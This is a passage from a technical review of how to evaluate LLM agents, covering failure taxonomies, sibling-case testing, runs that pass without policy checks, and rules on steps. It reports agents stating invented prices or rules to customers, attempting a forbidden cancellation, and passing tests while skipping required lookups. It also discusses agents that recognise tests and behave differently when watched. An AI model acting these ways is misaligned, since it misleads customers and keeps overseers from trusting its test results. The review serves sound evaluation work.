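| *FALAT* | A program, compared with the labelled step | Exactly right in 46% of one set and 29% of the other |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The 0.91 overstates how well the annotators agreed, because the researchers kept only runs on which at least two of the three had chosen the same step. On those runs, the annotators agreed much less about the kind of error than about where it occurred.

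The models did worse. In about a quarter of *ReCast*'s runs, the judges reached no majority and people had to decide. *FALAT*'s program often missed the exact step but usually picked one close to it, which may be enough for a developer who then reads that part of the record. A model can shorten the search, but developers should check its answer with a rerun before spending much time on a repair.

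### What failure taxonomies add

A taxonomy gives testers a fixed set of labels, so they can count how often each problem recurs. Taxonomies for whole runs are broader than the schemes for faulty tool calls, because they also cover misunderstandings, poor checking and stopping too early. MAST, for example, lists 14 failure types for systems of several agents. Sebin and colleagues applied it to agents that diagnose computer outages. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from debates in which several agents discuss a question before answering.

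| Taxonomy | Runs | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| FAMA, by Saeidi and colleagues | Failed customer-service and similar tasks, with small open models | Broken policy, wrong retrieval from tool results, misread context or invention, incomplete work |
| MAST, as used by Sebin and colleagues | 310 runs on computer outages | System design, misalignment between agents, checking of the work |
| Pitre and colleagues | 3,211 failed debates | Reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, use of tools and evidence |

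The invented Lisbon run would count as wrong retrieval in FAMA and as a tool or evidence error in Pitre and colleagues' scheme. In MAST it would probably come under checking, because the agent never confirmed what it had read. Percentages from different taxonomies therefore aren't comparable. The types of failure reported also vary with the source. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted 397 failures from academic papers and 1,196 from GitHub, where developers report problems with their software. The failures from papers mostly concerned planning and reasoning, while the GitHub ones mostly concerned tools, infrastructure and the execution of steps. Part of this difference may come from what researchers and developers can see and choose to report.

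Labels are most informative when a tester also applies them to successful runs. Sebin and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs, which makes sense when an agent has to keep checking whether a service has recovered. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates. A wrong framing of the question persisted despite correction in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Part of that gap follows almost by definition, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its mistakes. The labels for failed debates also came from summaries of how each one had failed, while a model that didn't know the outcome labeled the successful ones.

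Sebin and colleagues' article also shows how one label can mislead. It names incorrect checking as the strongest predictor of failure, but later lists it among the errors from which agents can recover. Both may be true, because the label covers agents that stop after a bad check as well as those that try again. The number of labels per run is also useful. Gemini-3-Flash's failed runs had 2.6 types of failure on average, against 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, so one repair is more likely to rescue a Gemini run.

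Agreement on these labels was fairly good in Pitre and colleagues' study. Three people labelled 200 failed debates, and their sets of labels overlapped by 0.82 for the broad categories and 0.73 for the detailed ones, where 1 means identical sets. The automatic labels scored 0.91 and 0.84 against the final human ones, on a measure that penalises both missed and false labels. Before seeing the taxonomy, the annotators had described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of what they described fitted one of its detailed labels.

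Saeidi and colleagues tested their labels differently, by rerunning the agent with helpers chosen to address its errors. One model checked the failed runs for each type of error, and another chose helpers for the most common types, such as a memory for earlier requests or a reminder of the relevant policy. On the shop tasks, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 38.0% to 40.5% with the chosen helpers, but fell to 26.9% with an earlier method that used a fixed set. On the airline tasks, it fell from 30.4% to 26.8% even with the chosen helpers. The results for other models were mostly better, but an improvement is only indirect evidence for a diagnosis, since a memory can help for many reasons. The leading causes were the same whether GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling, which shows the labels are repeatable, although two models from one company could easily make the same mistakes.

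### Testing a cause on sibling cases

Rerunning a task with a repair can show what went wrong in that run, but not whether the agent will make the same mistake elsewhere. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sibling cases, which keep the suspected cause of the mistake and change everything else.

Their system first has a model explain a failed run by identifying the wrong or missing action, where in the task it happened, the condition that triggered it and the right action. The system then builds new cases, called siblings, with the same trigger but different data, tools, subject or output format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet and stopped without saving the required report, a sibling task could be to query a database and save the answer in another format. The same agent attempts each sibling three times, and a judge model decides whether it made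 the same mistake. A wrong calculation or a failed attempt to save would count as a different mistake.

For the Lisbon run, the proposed cause is that the agent misreads results that list several categories on one line. The siblings could be a hotel search that lists room types, a shop page that lists a shirt's stock in five sizes, and a train timetable with three classes. If the agent misreads most of them, the developer should change how tools present such lists. If it reads them all correctly, the cause may be specific to the flight search.

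Huang and colleagues collected 239 explanations and tested 119 of them before the budget for the search ran out:

| Result | Meaning | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring behaviour | The mistake recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Weak | It recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two-thirds | 26 |
| Specific to the task | It recurred in none | 48 |
| Unverified | Fewer than three siblings | 25 |

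A model read the record of each run, the task and the test's feedback, then explained what went wrong. Of the 94 explanations with enough sibling cases to check, about half (51%) described a mistake that recurred in no sibling case, and only 21% described one that recurred widely. A developer who trusts such an explanation without testing it will therefore often fix something that doesn't affect other tasks. But a mistake that doesn't recur can still be real. The model may have named the wrong trigger, or the new cases may have been easier.

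A mistake can be classified as "recurring" even if most attempts are free of it, because a sibling counts if the mistake occurs in at least one of three attempts. Suppose an agent makes a certain mistake in 30% of attempts. The chance that a sibling counts is then 66%, and the chance that at least two of three siblings count is 73%, so the method would usually classify the mistake as recurring.

The siblings need checking, so the system requires that a reference solution passes and that an agent that does nothing fails. These two checks rejected 349 of 1,451 attempts to build a case. A second model then read the remaining cases and rejected another 638, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut.

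Huang and colleagues also group mistakes with the same cause and describe each group in a sentence. These descriptions are much more specific than a taxonomy's labels. In one comparison, 264 failures with the broad label "incomplete" fell into 163 groups, including one for agents that planned a call without making it and one for agents that kept researching until the run ended. Two people accepted 90% of the descriptions they checked and rejected 83% of similar but wrong ones. However, 361 of the 565 groups in the full collection contain only one failure, so their descriptions don't yet show a pattern.

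### Right results reached by wrong steps

The record of a passed run can show that the agent was lucky. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says he made it that morning. The airline allows free cancellation within 24 hours of booking. Some agents cancelled without looking up the booking date. The customer was telling the truth, so the final records were right, but they would also have cancelled for a customer who lied.

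To find such cases, Rabinovich and colleagues had a model turn the airline's policy into short programs that check whether a change is allowed. For every change an agent made, they checked whether it had obtained the information the policy check needed earlier in the run, using any tool. They tested six models on τ²-bench's corrected airline tasks, with 200 runs each.

In 8–17% of the runs that changed a record, depending on the model, the agent reached the right final state without making a necessary check. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was available. Im cites the figure as the share of state-changing calls that violated policy, but it is a share of runs, and the changes themselves were allowed. The figure probably understates how common skipped checks are among passed runs, because the total also includes failed runs.

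Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, look for a wider range of faults. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, and a judge model examined each run for six things: whether the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, did what it claimed, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. A success counted only if all six were in order:

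| Model | Shop, original | Shop, all six in order | Airline, original | Airline, all six in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes had at least one fault, and Mistral fell behind Kimi on the shop tasks. The researchers read all 131 suspect airline runs and confirmed about 94–95% of them. The judge, which was also GPT-5, therefore raised few false alarms on the airline tasks, but this check doesn't show how many faults it missed.

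In the airline runs, only 24–35% of the violations, depending on the model, were actions that broke the policy. Most of the rest were false statements to the customer, such as an invented price or rule. The reply is part of the output, so these statements are ordinary functional failures that τ-bench's narrow check of the reply didn't catch. A better check would find many of them without examining the agent's steps.

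Other studies report very different shares because they count different things. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a broken procedural rule in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. Across the paper's runs of this model, the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which the instructions forbid but which seldom does harm. *PolicyGuide* (2026) uses Rabinovich and colleagues' idea but counts individual changes. In the passed runs of an ordinary agent, 25.4% of changes on the airline tasks and 47.6% on the shop tasks lacked a necessary lookup. Before relying on any such percentage, an evaluator should check which rules it covers and whether it counts runs or calls.

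### The dispute over checking the path

The case against checking an agent's steps is that a good solution can take many routes. ACEBench, one of the benchmarks that Saeidi and colleagues used, scores "process accuracy" by dividing the number of steps that match an ideal sequence by the length of that sequence. An agent that looks up the fare rules before the reservation could lose credit, although the traveller gets the same result. Amazon's data in *SABER* suggest that such differences are mostly harmless. Extra or missing writes accounted for most of the harm, while each extra or missing lookup cut the odds of success by at most 19%, and for some models the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

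An agent's steps need checking because some rules apply to the steps themselves. An agent that charges a card without asking, or opens another customer's reservation, may still leave the right records. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use customer-management software, includes a task where the agent must refuse to cancel another person's appointment. GPT-5.5 called the cancellation tool twice. The protected records were still intact at the end, and the judge accepted the refusal. Only the list of forbidden calls revealed the attempts. In a system without the same protection, the calls could have cancelled the appointment.

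Both arguments are right about different kinds of step. A tester should check a step if the company would object to the agent skipping or taking it even when the result is right, and leave the other steps to the agent. Sometimes even an extra lookup matters, for instance if each search costs money or exposes personal data. In an example from *AgentTrustCI* (2026), an agent may fetch a product directly but must not search the catalogue first, so a run that searches fails even if it then gives a correct description. Whoever owns the process decides whether the search is acceptable, and the test case has to state that decision because nobody can infer it from the agent's answer.

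Few tasks need a rule about the order of steps, but some do. In one τ²-bench airline task, the customer has a basic economy ticket, which doesn't allow flight changes. The agent may upgrade the cabin and then change the flights, but not the reverse. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a run in which the agent tried to change the flights first and an added safeguard blocked the call. Without the safeguard, both orders might have produced the same final records.

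### Adding steps to the expected result

A tester can state such rules next to the expected records. For the Lisbon flight, they might be:

| Kind of rule | Rule | What satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Required | The agent finds out the fare type of K7Q2 | Any call that returns it |
| Order | It does so before it changes the reservation | The lookup comes before the first write |
| Order | The traveller agrees to the fee before the charge | A message that a person or judge model reads as agreement |
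| Prohibited | Opening another traveller's reservation | No such call, even one that the tool rejects |

If `result_right` stands for the usual check of the records and the reply, the test then has three more conditions:

```
steps_right  = (all(found(step, run_record) for step in required)
                and all(comes_before(a, b, run_record) for a, b in ordered)
                and not any(attempted(step, run_record) for step in prohibited))

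passed = result_right and steps_right
```

The tester should save the two parts separately, because a single fail would not show which part was false. If only `steps_right` is false, the traveller got the right booking, but the developer has a compliance problem to fix.

*MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating tests from policies, uses the same kinds of rule. In its experiments with six models, agents failed 10,895 individual checks. In 58% of these failures, the agent never made a required call. Calls in the wrong order were rare, so a tester with little time should first check that the required calls were made.

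The rules also have to check a tool call's arguments. In one *CRM-Agent-Bench* task, an agent called the required tool for checking product compatibility but asked for compatible products instead of incompatible ones. The judge accepted the reply, so only the argument check detected the error.

Badly written rules raise many false alarms. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write programs that search a run for the necessary lookups, then compared the programs' results with one researcher's labels for about 400 runs. Claude Sonnet 4's version made no mistakes. GPT-5.1-Codex's version found every real case, but 59–65% of its alarms were false, mostly because it overlooked lookups that the agent had made. It would have flagged 17–20% of runs for a skipped check, when the true figure was 7%. Before using a rule, a tester should try it on the reference solution and on several correct runs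 that took different routes.

### What ordinary cases can't settle

A set of cases gives evidence only about the conditions it contains. Testers can easily miss this when a case appears to cover a rule but the agent never reaches the point where the rule applies. *PROBE* (2026) describes an attempt to test an airline agent's limit on the number of passengers. The simulated customer kept asking for eight seats, but the agent never called the booking tool, so the test did not show whether it would respect the limit. Testers can detect such gaps by using the run record to count how often each rule had a chance to apply.

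Some conditions are missing because nobody has thought of them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of incidents in an agent system in real use. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they stopped 87% from happening again. The best detector was a person reading the system's output. The review covers only one system over a short period, but the pattern is unsurprising because testers usually write a case for a problem after they have seen it.

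Tests can also mislead if the agent recognises them and behaves differently as a result. Test environments often have telltale features, such as invented names, a clock that always shows the same time or customers who never change their minds. An agent that always asks for confirmation when it notices these features, but often skips it otherwise, would pass every case. Running more such cases would only make the tester more confident in the wrong conclusion. Reading the records may help if the agent mentions the test in its messages, but an agent can react to these features without mentioning them.

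A tester can make a test harder to recognize by copying real requests and records with the personal details replaced. The tester can also have people check a random sample of real runs and compare the success rate with the test's. A large gap would be a warning, although it could also mean that real requests are harder or that the test's expected results are wrong.

Neither of these is in itself a functional failure, which a tester could demonstrate by rerunning the case. With a missing condition, there is no output to judge until someone adds the condition to a case, and any wrong result is then an ordinary functional failure. An agent that recognises tests is harder to deal with, because its output depends on whether it takes the situation to be real. It can fail a customer and then handle the same request correctly when a tester tries to reproduce the failure.
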